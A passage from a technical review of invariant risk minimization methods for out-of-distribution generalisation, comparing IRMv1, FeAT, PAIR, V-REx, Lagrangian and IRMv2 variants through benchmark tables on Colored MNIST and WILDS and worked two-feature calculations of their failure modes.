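| Bonsai, frozen | 70.28 ± 0.72 | 76.71 ± 4.10 |
| FeAT, frozen | 70.57 ± 0.68 | 82.33 ± 1.77 |
| Network trained without colour | 71.97 ± 0.34 | 86.55 ± 0.27 |

On the standard task, FeAT beats both kinds of ERM features by more than the error bars, but its 0.29-point lead over Bonsai is not meaningful. On the variant, FeAT leads Bonsai by 5.6 points, although the error bars still overlap slightly.

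The second round of FeAT reached 70.64% on the standard task without an invariance penalty, and IRMv1 ends at 70.57%. The penalty is still needed because the frozen features also contain colour, and ERM on the same features scores only 17.27%. But the network learned the invariant feature through FeAT's sorting of examples, and the penalty only selected it from the frozen features.

The two ERM rows fit poorly with the claim that IRMv1 rarely learns new features. If IRMv1 only reweighted existing features, letting it change the hidden layers should make little difference, but doing so adds 7.5 points on the standard task. Perhaps IRMv1 strengthens a shape feature that ERM had learned only weakly, as we would expect from Proposition 4.3.

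On WILDS, the improvements for IRMv1 are smaller:

| Task and measure | ERM features | Bonsai features | FeAT features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 75.68 ± 7.41 | 73.59 ± 6.16 | 77.97 ± 3.09 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 68.84 ± 0.95 | 68.39 ± 2.01 | 70.33 ± 1.14 |
| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | 33.45 ± 1.07 | 32.51 ± 1.23 | 34.04 ± 0.70 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 28.76 ± 0.45 | 27.60 ± 1.57 | 29.66 ± 1.52 |
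| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy | 52.00 ± 0.00 | 47.11 ± 0.63 | 52.89 ± 0.63 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells), average accuracy | 30.10 ± 0.05 | 23.35 ± 0.43 | 29.99 ± 0.19 |

IRMv1 scores higher with FeAT features than with ERM features on five of the six tasks, but only the 0.89-point gain on Amazon exceeds the error bars. On RxRx1, it scores slightly lower with FeAT features. Five small gains in the same direction are some evidence that FeAT features help, but they are much smaller than the effect on Colored MNIST.

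The separate effects of the features and the penalty are clearest on CivilComments. Replacing ERM with IRMv1 in the last stage raises worst-group accuracy from 55.53% to 68.84% when the features come from ERM. With FeAT features, ERM already reaches 68.11%, and switching to IRMv1 adds 2.2 points, which is within the error bars. FeAT features and IRMv1 therefore appear to fix largely the same problem.

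Refitting the last layer with DFR measures more directly what the hidden layers contain, and by this measure FeAT changes them little. FeAT features score 95.28% on Camelyon17, compared with 95.14% for ERM features, and both score 77.34% on CivilComments. The largest difference is 1.6 points, on FMoW, which is again within the error bars. These results fit the position of Rosenfeld and colleagues better than the claim that ERM misses important features.

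The two groups also got different results with Bonsai. Zhang and colleagues report 79.1% for IRMv1 with frozen Bonsai features on Camelyon17, while Chen and colleagues measured 73.59%, below their own result for ERM features. Chen and colleagues attribute such results to Bonsai's instability. Except on RxRx1, they also trained ERM, Bonsai and FeAT for the same number of steps, not counting Bonsai's extra synthesis round. This may have put Bonsai at a disadvantage, because it retrains a whole network in each round and needs more steps to converge.

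## Penalty schedules, conflicting gradients and other ways to optimise

Most IRMv1 runs include a short spell of nearly ordinary training. They begin with a small λ and jump to a large one partway through. Kamath and colleagues list the settings for their Colored MNIST runs, which they drew at random from the same ranges as the 2019 experiments:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| λ before the jump | 1 |
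| Time of the jump | after 50 to 250 of 501 steps |
| λ after the jump | 100 to 1,000,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Hidden units per layer | 64 to 511 |

Each step uses the full training set. The optimiser is Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. λ is sampled uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so it jumps to a value above 10,000 in half of the runs.

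The barrier near zero explains why the jump has to wait. In the earlier example with shape as the only feature, there is no barrier at λ = 1, so the loading grows almost as it would under ERM. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, it needs about 70 steps to pass 0.24, which is where the barrier stands at λ = 100. A jump to λ = 100 therefore has to come later than that. (This calculation and the other two-feature calculations below are worked examples, not published results.)

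The jump is so large because the small colour loading that remains at the penalised minimum shrinks roughly as 105/λ, so reducing it to 0.01 requires λ = 10,000.

A large λ also makes the objective much steeper. In the single-feature example, its curvature at the correct loading is $1+\lambda/2$, and gradient descent diverges there if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. This limit is 1.33 at λ = 1 and 0.0004 at λ = 10,000. Dividing the whole objective by λ after λ jumps doesn't move the minima, and it reduces the curvature to about one half. The 2019 sample code for Example 1 rescales the objective in a similar way. Adam adapts to the new scale only gradually, so its steps can be too long just after the jump.

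None of this determines which λ to use. Arjovsky and colleagues picked the run with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, which requires the test data. Kamath and colleagues ran 100 random settings and found the IRMv1 model with the lowest objective on the training environments, with λ fixed at 1,000,000 for the comparison. With the squared loss, that model had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero, although IRMv1 runs in general had a much lower test loss than ERM runs.

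### Collapse to a constant output

*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, reports failures when the penalty was too weak or too strong. With too weak a penalty, the network behaved as under ERM, with more than 80% training accuracy and about 10% test accuracy. The most common failure came from too strong a penalty, which made the network give the same output for every image. Accuracy then stayed at 50% in all environments for the rest of training.

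The programmer's explanation, that the penalty is zero when all images look alike to the classifier because every classifier is then equally good, is nearly right. With equally many examples of each class, a constant output $c$ has a scale gradient of $c^2$ under the squared loss, so the penalty is zero only at $c=0$, the output that expresses no preference between the classes. This is the trap near zero in a full-sized network.

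The most important remedy was to start at λ = 0 and raise it slightly in every epoch (pass through the data). With this schedule, the implementation reached more than 70% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, though the result still depended on the random seed. The programmer later found the original code, saw that it raises λ in a single jump rather than gradually, and concluded that the important thing is to begin as ERM. Both schedules let the network train past the point where the barrier would be before λ is large enough to create it.

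The programmer also stopped each run once accuracy was acceptable in every environment, including the test environment, and admitted that this is bad practice. Doing it properly would require a fourth environment used only to decide when to stop.

### When the two gradients disagree

The gradients of the ordinary loss and the penalty often push the weights in opposite directions. When the weights are near zero in the two-feature model, a step that lowers the ordinary loss raises the shape and colour loadings in the ratio 5 to 7, and a step that lowers the penalty reduces them in almost the same ratio. At the ERM solution the ordinary loss has zero gradient, so only the penalty moves the weights at first, but the two gradients conflict again as the colour loading falls. Wherever a penalised run stops, the two gradients either cancel exactly or are both zero.

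Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, find such conflicts for several OOD objectives and over a range of penalty weights. They treat the ordinary loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that these solutions achieve.

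A fixed weighted sum cannot reach every point on this front. Suppose three networks have losses of 1, 4 and 5 and penalties of 5, 4 and 1. None is better than another on both counts. But the middle network has a lower weighted sum than the first only if λ exceeds 3, and a lower one than the last only if λ is below 1/3, so no λ gives it the lowest sum of the three, even if it is the compromise one wants. This happens wherever the front bulges away from low values.

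Whether the wanted solution lies in such a place depends on the task. In the two-feature model with the usual Colored MNIST rates, the front near the invariant predictor has a shape that lets a weighted sum approach it, and a larger λ always brings the minimum closer to that predictor. The remaining difficulty is getting past the trap.

### Pareto IRM

PAIR, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes both the objectives and how it combines them. It adds the V-REx penalty, the variance of the loss across environments, because some predictors that use colour have zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower training loss than the invariant one. In the two-feature model, a predictor with zero scale gradients has a squared loss of $\tfrac12(1-ru-s_ev)$. This loss is equal in environments with different $s_e$ only if $v$ is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that for all two-bit tasks of this kind, the two constraints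 together admit exactly the same predictors as the original IRM constraint.

PAIR first minimises the ordinary loss alone. It then passes the three objectives to an existing solver, with a preference for each, usually 1 for the ordinary loss, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for V-REx. The solver searches for a Pareto optimal solution at which each objective multiplied by its preference gives the same number. If the ordinary loss were 0.5, the IRMv1 penalty would have to be $5\times10^{-11}$. A penalty that small is rarely possible on real data, so the preferences mainly set a direction for the optimisation. At every step the solver computes each objective's gradient separately and chooses new weights for combining them, so that the step brings the three products closer together. To save computation, it can choose the weights from the last layer's gradients alone.

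These are mean test accuracies over ten runs, on Colored MNIST and on the variant with stronger shape from the FeAT experiments. "Fixed weights" means the same three objectives in an ordinary weighted sum:

| Method | Colored MNIST (%) | Variant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.9 | 73.3 ± 0.9 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 ± 1.9 | 76.8 ± 3.2 |
| V-REx | 68.6 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weights | 65.8 ± 2.9 | 81.6 ± 2.0 |
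| PAIR | 69.2 ± 0.7 | 83.7 ± 1.2 |
| Network trained without colour | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.3 |

PAIR beats IRMv1 by 6.9 points on the variant, but V-REx alone beats IRMv1 by 6.1, and PAIR's lead over V-REx is within the error bars on both tasks. PAIR has a larger advantage over fixed weights. On the variant, an extensive search over pre-training lengths and both penalty weights found no fixed setting that did better than PAIR. PAIR may therefore do more to reduce tuning than to raise the best achievable accuracy.

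On the WILDS tasks the results were as follows. (PovertyMap, which did not appear in the earlier comparisons, estimates wealth from satellite images.)

| Task and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | Fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
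| FMoW, worst-group accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| RxRx1, average accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.8 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |

PAIR outperforms IRMv1 on every task and has the best average rank of the nine methods compared. The solver probably contributes little to the two largest improvements, on iWildCam and RxRx1. Fixed weights achieve nearly the same results, and in the FeAT experiments plain IRMv1 trained on top of ERM features scored 28.8 and 30.1 on these tasks. IRMv1's scores of 15.1 and 8.2 in this table look like failed training runs, which a good starting point can prevent. ERM still outperforms PAIR on both tasks.

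Chen and colleagues use the same idea to choose among trained models, weighing the OOD penalties alongside validation accuracy. On Colored MNIST, selection by accuracy on the training environments picked IRMv1 models with 9.9% accuracy in the reversed environment. Adding the penalties raised this to 24.2%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. On the camera-trap dataset Terra Incognita, the combined rule raised IRMv1's accuracy at the worst location from 35.6% to 37.0% but lowered the average over the four locations from 44.9% to 41.1%.

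### Multipliers instead of a huge penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique for constrained problems, can enforce zero scale gradients without a very large λ. It keeps a moderate squared penalty and adds a term that is linear in each scale gradient. For $N$ training environments the objective becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_eR^e+\lambda\sum_eG_e^2+\sum_e\nu_eG_e,$$

where the multiplier $\nu_e$ is a number that starts at zero. After each step, training adds a multiple of the current $G_e$ to $\nu_e$. If the outputs in one environment stay too small, its multiplier becomes more and more negative until it forces them up.

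In the two-feature model, with multipliers of $-5.25$ for the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and $+5.25$ for the other, the ordinary loss plus the linear terms forms a bowl whose only minimum is the invariant predictor, $(0.5,0)$, even at λ = 0. In a squared penalty, $2\lambda G_e$ plays the role of the multiplier, but it is zero once $G_e$ is zero, so it can match these values only while some violation remains. The penalty method therefore needs λ to grow without limit, and a huge λ also creates the trap.

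Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, compared the two methods on four tasks. For Colored MNIST they used λ = 10,000 in the penalty method and λ = 1 in the Lagrangian method. A second version has shape right 90% of the time and colour right 100% and 80% of the time in training. The other two tasks use images made of two superimposed waves. The orientation of the coarse wave (shape) matches the label 75% of the time. That of the fine wave (texture) matches it in all or 80% of the training examples, depending on the environment, but is unrelated to it in the test. Each cell gives the training and test values, averaged over ten runs, and the oracle is ERM on data whose spurious feature carries no information:

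| Task | ERM | IRMv1, penalty | IRMv1, Lagrangian | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, regression: loss | 0.16 / 1.37 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Waves, classification: loss | 0.24 / 1.16 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.47 |
| Colored MNIST: loss | 0.36 / 1.44 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.58 |
| Second version: loss | 0.13 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.24 |
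| Waves, classification: accuracy | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Colored MNIST: accuracy | 0.85 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Second version: accuracy | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.94 |

A zero output gives a loss of 0.69, or $\ln 2$, in two-class problems and 1.00 in the regression task. The penalty method ends at these losses every time. Huh and Baidya observed this collapse even when they applied the penalty only in the later part of training, so delaying the penalty does not always prevent it.

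On Colored MNIST, the collapsed networks still classify 73% of training images correctly, but only 23% of test images. Although their outputs are too small to affect the loss, the sign alone determines the predicted class, and in many runs the sign evidently still depends on colour.

The Lagrangian method avoids the collapse and brings test accuracy close to the oracle's on the second version. It does less well when measured by loss. On Colored MNIST, its test loss is no better than a zero output's, and in the regression task its training loss of 0.23 is well below the oracle's 0.46, which is possible only if the model uses texture. Better optimisation can satisfy the IRMv1 constraint more exactly, but it cannot rule out unwanted predictors that also satisfy it.

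Huh and Baidya therefore propose a different constraint, MRI, which requires the average of output times label to be the same in every environment. In the two-feature model this average is $ru+s_ev$, so the constraint is a single linear condition that forces $v=0$, and no trap forms near zero. With the Lagrangian method, MRI had test losses of 0.46, 0.47, 0.64 and 0.29 on the four tasks, in the order of the table. MRI requires the extra assumption that neither the balance of the labels nor the distribution of the invariant features changes between environments. On two-class versions of Terra Incognita and VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, neither MRI nor IRMv1 had a higher test accuracy than ERM.

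### A penalty strength that training sets itself

Another line of work learns λ along with the network. It grew out of Lai and Wang (2024), who reinterpreted the penalty in terms of total variation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) summarises and extends this reinterpretation. Total variation is the integral of the size of a function's gradient and measures how much the function changes overall. Engineers minimise it to remove noise from images without blurring their edges.

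The IRMv1 penalty averages the squares of the gradients, and under some conditions it is a squared form of total variation. The 2024 version averages the gradients' absolute values and squares the result. For scale gradients of 0.08 and 0 in two equally weighted environments, the IRMv1 penalty is 0.0032 and the new penalty is 0.0016, so the new form penalises a violation in a single environment less. The two penalties are equal when all environments have the same scale gradient, so the trap for a single invariant feature remains.

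The 2024 analysis also concluded that λ should depend on the feature extractor Φ but gave no practical way to arrange this. Wang and colleagues write λ as a function $\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)$ with trainable parameters Ψ. Training alternates between updating Φ to lower the loss plus the penalty and updating Ψ to *raise* the penalty term. λ multiplies a quantity that is never negative, so a small enough update of Ψ either increases λ or leaves it unchanged. The result resembles a penalty schedule in which λ grows faster while the violation is large. The multipliers in the Lagrangian method, by contrast, can take either sign and can shrink again.

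Wang and colleagues prove that their procedure converges if the $k$-th update has length $1/k^p$ with $p>1$. But the lengths of such updates add up to a finite total, at most 1.65 for $p=2$, so the parameters would converge for any objective. The theorem does not show that they converge to a good solution. In the experiments, the learned λ outperformed the 2024 version in most cases.

### IRM Games

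IRM Games, a 2020 proposal by Ahuja and colleagues, has no squared-gradient penalty. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, describe the method and include it in a comparison of seven IRM variants. (This is not the group that developed Bonsai.)

In IRM Games, each training environment has its own classifier on top of a shared representation, and the prediction is the average of all the classifiers' outputs. Each classifier is trained to reduce the loss of this averaged prediction in its own environment. The goal is an equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone would not reduce the loss in its environment. Because changing one classifier changes the average, the average must then be optimal in every environment, which is the original IRM constraint.

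Zhang and colleagues object that IRM Games produces an ensemble rather than a single invariant predictor. Their alternative, BLOC-IRM, fits a separate classifier to each environment, averages the classifiers' weights and trains the representation so that the averaged classifier works in every environment. Averaging alone left the scale gradients far from zero, so they restored a squared-gradient penalty. BLOC-IRM had the highest average accuracy on both CelebA and PACS, but it beat ERM by one point or less. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise smiling faces and hair colour is the spurious feature, average accuracy was 73.4% for BLOC-IRM, 72.5% for IRMv1, 72.2% for IRM Games and 72.4% for ERM. On PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, the figures were 70.3%, 68.9%, 68.1% and 70.0%, in the same order.

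### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Nearly all Colored MNIST experiments follow the original in computing every step from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues reran seven methods with batches of 1,024. They tested each model in 19 environments, with the rate β at which colour disagrees with the label running from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the average accuracy and the gap between the best and worst environments. IRMv0 in the table is a variant that penalises the gradient of the whole last layer instead of the dummy classifier:

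| Method | Full batch: average (%) | Full batch: gap | Batch of 1,024: average (%) | Batch of 1,024: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 ± 0.33 | 3.43 | 68.33 ± 0.31 | 2.04 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39 ± 0.34 | 4.69 | 68.37 ± 0.28 | 1.32 |
| IRM Games | 65.69 ± 0.42 | 8.75 | 67.73 ± 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Fishr | 67.49 ± 0.39 | 4.37 | 68.69 ± 0.19 | 2.13 |

Small batches help every method and nearly erase the differences between them, so some of the published rankings may reflect the batch size. Three techniques for improving large-batch training helped less. The best raised the average over the seven methods from 67.0% to 67.6%, compared with 68.4% for small batches. ERM on grayscale images still scores highest, at 73.4%.

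Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to noise in the gradient, which can move a run out of a poor local minimum. This explanation is consistent with the trap near zero. In the two-feature model, a batch of 1,024 images from one environment estimates the scale gradient at the ERM solution with an error of about a quarter of the gradient's size, which is enough to disturb the path but seldom to reverse it. Noise may not be the only cause, because small batches also allow 49 updates per pass through the data instead of one. Small batches don't always help, though. Huh and Baidya used batches of 256 on Colored MNIST, and their penalised runs collapsed. The optimiser can matter even without an invariance penalty. In *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative*, Zhang and Liu (2026) changed only the power by which an Adam-like optimiser rescales its steps, and this raised a linear classifier's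 accuracy across environments by up to 0.87 points, though they used a single random seed.

Results across the 19 environments also show a weakness in the usual test at β = 0.9. With full-batch training, IRM Games did best at that value, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1, but the order was reversed below β = 0.4.

The reversal follows from how accuracy depends on β. For a fixed network, β only sets the share of test images whose colour agrees with the label rather than conflicting with it, so accuracy is linear in β. The average over the 19 values is therefore the accuracy at β = 0.5, where colour carries no information, and the gap is 0.9 times the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of image. An ERM network that follows colour should have an average near 50% and a gap near 90 points, and the measured values are 49.2% and 90.7 points.

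IRM Games has a lower average than IRMv1 and a large gap, so it can come first at β = 0.9 only if its accuracy *rises* with β. In that case, it has learned to use colour the wrong way round, which raises its accuracy on a test with reversed colours. Two test environments, one at each end of the range, would be enough to detect this.

Huh and Baidya point out that accuracy can fail to reveal a dependence on colour. In the two-feature model, shape alone determines the sign of the output whenever the shape loading exceeds the size of the colour loading, so all such predictors have the same accuracy. The predictor $(0.5,0.35)$ is right 75% of the time in every environment, as is the invariant predictor. But its squared loss rises from 0.25 in training to 0.65 when colour reverses, which is higher than the loss from always outputting zero.

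## When a zero penalty does not mean invariance

A network can still rely on colour after training has brought the IRMv1 penalty to exactly zero. A zero penalty means that rescaling the network's output would not lower the loss in any training environment. Invariance on the training environments is a stronger property, because it requires the average label, given the network's features, to be the same in each of them. OOD accuracy depends on a still stronger condition, that this also holds in environments that nobody has sampled. Some known predictors have zero penalty but are not invariant on the training environments, and others are invariant there but not in unsampled environments.

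### A predictor with zero penalty that uses colour

Kamath and colleagues found their example by changing the rates in the two-feature model. Shape now predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so its correlation with the label is $r=0.8$. Colour is correct 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, which gives $s_e=0.6$ and $0.5$. Shape is the better predictor in both environments. The FeAT and PAIR experiments use the same rates in the variant of Colored MNIST with stronger shape.

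Setting both scale gradients to zero and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$(s_1-s_2)\,v\,(2ru-1)=0.$$

If $v=0$, we get the invariant predictor or the zero predictor, as before. If $u=1/(2r)$, every term that contains $s_e$ cancels and the scale gradient becomes $u^2+v^2-ru$. It is zero when

$$v=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{4r^2}}.$$

The square root is real and positive only if $r^2>\tfrac12$, so shape must predict the label correctly more than 85.4% of the time. Colored MNIST, at 75%, has no such solutions. At $r=0.8$ there are two, $(0.625,\,0.331)$ and its mirror image $(0.625,\,-0.331)$. Both have zero penalty for every value of $s_e$.

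The next table gives the losses, calculated from the model. The last column is for a test environment in which colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | $(u,v)$ | Scale gradients | Average training loss | Loss at $s=-0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.692, 0.246) | ±0.0013 | 0.156 | 0.304 |
| Invariant | (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Zero penalty, uses colour | (0.625, 0.331) | 0 | 0.159 | 0.382 |
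| Mirror image | (0.625, −0.331) | 0 | 0.341 | 0.118 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a very large λ, IRMv1 chooses the zero-penalty predictor with the lowest training loss, $(0.625,\,0.331)$. This predictor uses colour more than the ERM predictor does and has a higher loss when colour reverses. Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the ERM predictor they list has a loss of 0.304. Either way, ERM's loss is lower than IRMv1's.

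To see how the scale gradient can be zero, compare the predictor's outputs with the best possible ones. Its output is 0.956 when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and 0.294 when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$. (The other two cases are the same with the signs reversed.) The best output in each case is the average label:

| Colour correlation | Features agree: share, best output | Contribution to $G_e$ | Features conflict: share, best output | Contribution to $G_e$ |
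|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74%, 0.946 | +0.007 | 26%, 0.385 | −0.007 |
| 0.5 | 70%, 0.929 | +0.018 | 30%, 0.500 | −0.018 |
| −0.8 | 18%, 0 | +0.164 | 82%, 0.976 | −0.164 |

The outputs are too large when the features agree and too small when they conflict. The dummy classifier can only scale all outputs together, so the two errors cancel. In the original IRM problem, the classifier can be any function, so it could correct each output value separately. This predictor does not qualify as invariant there, because an output of 0.294 should be corrected to 0.385 in one training environment and 0.500 in the other. Restricting the classifier to linear functions therefore changes which predictors count as invariant. Kamath and colleagues show that adding dimensions to the representation does not help, since linear classifiers on it admit the same predictors as a single scalar.

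### Training moves in the wrong direction

In the earlier example with $r=0.5$, the first IRMv1 step after ERM raised the shape loading and lowered the colour loading. With $r=0.8$, $2ru$ is greater than 1 in the environment where colour is more reliable, so the scale gradient there is positive at the ERM solution. The penalty then lowers both loadings, shape's 3.7 times as fast as colour's. As shape's loading falls, the colour loading that minimises the ordinary loss rises. Kamath and colleagues traced the minimum of the IRMv1 objective as λ increases and found that it moves smoothly from the ERM solution to $(0.625,\,0.331)$, with reliance on colour growing along the way.

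The effect appears only when λ is very large. The scale gradients of 0.0013 at the ERM solution are so small that a λ of 100 shifts each loading by less than 0.01. The predictor $(0.625,\,0.331)$ has a lower IRMv1 objective than ERM only above $\lambda\approx1{,}940$. Sampling noise also matters, because with 25,000 images per environment, as in Colored MNIST, the standard error of each scale gradient is about 0.002, larger than the gradient itself.

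This may explain why real networks show the failure only weakly. Kamath and colleagues repeated their Colored MNIST runs with the new rates. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. For both methods, the network with the best training objective did about as well on the test as a constant output of zero. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processes digit and colour separately, especially when colour was the invariant feature and digit the spurious one. The disadvantage was generally harder to see with the logistic loss.

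Accuracy would not reveal this failure in the two-feature model, because ERM, the invariant predictor and $(0.625,\,0.331)$ are all correct 90% of the time in every environment. But in the PAIR experiments, ERM and IRMv1 both stayed below 80% accuracy on this variant. Those networks must have made other mistakes, such as misreading digits, memorising noisy labels or relying on colour more than the model predicts, so their accuracies do not directly test the theory.

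### How special are these rates?

The condition $r^2>\tfrac12$ only ensures that the extra predictors exist. IRMv1 also has to prefer one of them to the invariant predictor. Comparing their training losses gives the condition on the average colour correlation:

$$\bar s>r\sqrt{2r^2-1}.$$

At $r=0.8$ the threshold is 0.42, so colour has to be right more than 71% of the time on average. If the average correlation is below −0.42, IRMv1 picks the mirror image instead, and between −0.42 and 0.42 it picks the invariant predictor. The threshold is always smaller than $r$, so whenever the extra predictors exist, there is a range in which colour is the weaker feature and IRMv1 still uses it. This range narrows as shape becomes more reliable, and at $r=0.9$ the threshold is 0.71.

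With the logistic loss, as with the squared loss, a predictor can have zero penalty without being invariant. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, shape is right 95% of the time, and colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The extra zero-penalty predictor has the same shape loading as the invariant predictor, 2.94, but also has a colour loading of 2.04, higher than ERM's 1.73. With the logistic loss, the phenomenon occurs whenever shape is right more than about 92.3% of the time.

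### V-REx on the same example

A strong V-REx penalty, which pushes the losses in all environments towards the same value, does lead to the invariant predictor here. In the two-feature model, the loss changes with $s_e$ at the rate $v(ru-1)$, so it is equal across environments only if $v=0$ or $u=1/r$. The lowest loss is $\tfrac12(1-r^2)$ with $v=0$ and $\tfrac12(1-r^2)/r^2$ with $u=1/r$. The first is smaller for any $r$ below 1 (0.180 against 0.281 at $r=0.8$), so V-REx favours the invariant predictor. This is consistent with its good result on the variant with stronger shape.

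V-REx has its own failure, and it shows up in Example 1, where IRMv1 works. There the error of the correct predictor, $\hat Y=X_1$, grows with the noise, and V-REx penalises the differences heavily. For a linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the error is

$$e^2\left[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\right]+b^2,$$

which is the same for every $e$ only at $a=0$ and $b=1$. The only linear predictor with equal losses is $\hat Y=X_2$, which relies entirely on the effect. Equal losses are a reasonable requirement when the environments are equally noisy, as in Colored MNIST. When they are not, a strong V-REx penalty can remove the cause and keep the effect. PAIR combines the two penalties, but their combination would exclude the correct predictor in Example 1 for the same reason.

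### Penalising the excess risk instead

Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, trace some of the known failures to the Gram matrix of the representation, $I_e=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$. This matrix records how large the features are and how they overlap. If $w$ is the shared classifier and $w_e$ the best one for environment $e$, IRMv1's penalty for the squared loss is proportional to $\|I_e(w-w_e)\|^2$. Khezeli and colleagues propose

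$$\left\|I_e^{1/2}(w-w_e)\right\|^2,$$

which equals the amount by which the risk in environment $e$ would fall if that environment had its own classifier. They call the resulting method IRMv2. It also refits $w$ to the pooled data at each step in place of a fixed dummy classifier.

The two penalties can differ greatly. Up to a constant factor, IRMv1's penalty is at least IRMv2's times the smallest eigenvalue of $I_e$, and at most IRMv2's times the largest. If a representation contains a spurious feature that is almost always zero, the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, so IRMv1's penalty can be far smaller than the reduction in risk that refitting would achieve.

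For a single output $f$, however, the Gram matrix is the number $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, so the penalties are proportional and are zero together unless the output is always zero. The predictor $(0.625,\,0.331)$ therefore has zero penalty under IRMv2 as well. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ would help with a different problem, the trap near zero. With shape as the only feature and $w$ fixed at 1, IRMv1's penalty is $u^2(u-r)^2$, whereas the excess risk is proportional to $(u-r)^2$, which has no second minimum.

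The new penalty also has a problem that arose in the derivation of IRMv1. In Example 1 with $e=1$, the representation $(X_1,cX_2)$ with the invariant classifier has an excess risk of 0.5 for every nonzero $c$ and 0 at $c=0$. The gradient with respect to $c$ is therefore zero wherever $c$ is nonzero, so gradient descent cannot move $c$ towards zero. More generally, IRMv2 gives the same value to any two representations related by an invertible matrix, so it cannot remove a feature by gradually shrinking it. In linear tasks, a representation with fewer dimensions than the input avoids the problem.

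IRMv2 had mixed results in tests. On the linear version of the cow and camel problem, it misclassified 45%, 35% and 23% of examples in the three environments, against 47%, 52% and 47% for IRMv1. But the oracle, which made no errors in the original tests, was wrong 42% to 50% of the time in this rerun, so something in the training set-up probably kept it from using the animal features. On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, IRMv2's accuracy was only 20.9 ± 0.9%, compared with 63.3 ± 6.6% for IRMv1, even when Khezeli and colleagues selected models on data from the test environment.

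### Invariances that hold only in training

A method that solved the original IRM problem exactly, with any function as the classifier, could still learn a spurious feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show this with a Gaussian model and unlimited data. The label is $y=+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. It determines the means of $d_c$ invariant and $d_e$ spurious features:

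$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\;\sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\;\sigma_e^2I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between environments. The learner observes an input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, from which it can in principle recover all the features.

For linear $f$ and linear representations, what a zero penalty implies depends on whether the number of training environments, $E$, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, $d_e$. If $E>d_e$, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier excludes the spurious features. If $E\le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor.

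The proof looks for a direction $p$ in which all environments agree. The projected feature $p^\top z_e$ has mean $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ (for $p$ of length 1), and its best weight is twice the ratio of $p^\top\mu_e$ to $\sigma_e^2$. The weight is the same everywhere if

$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

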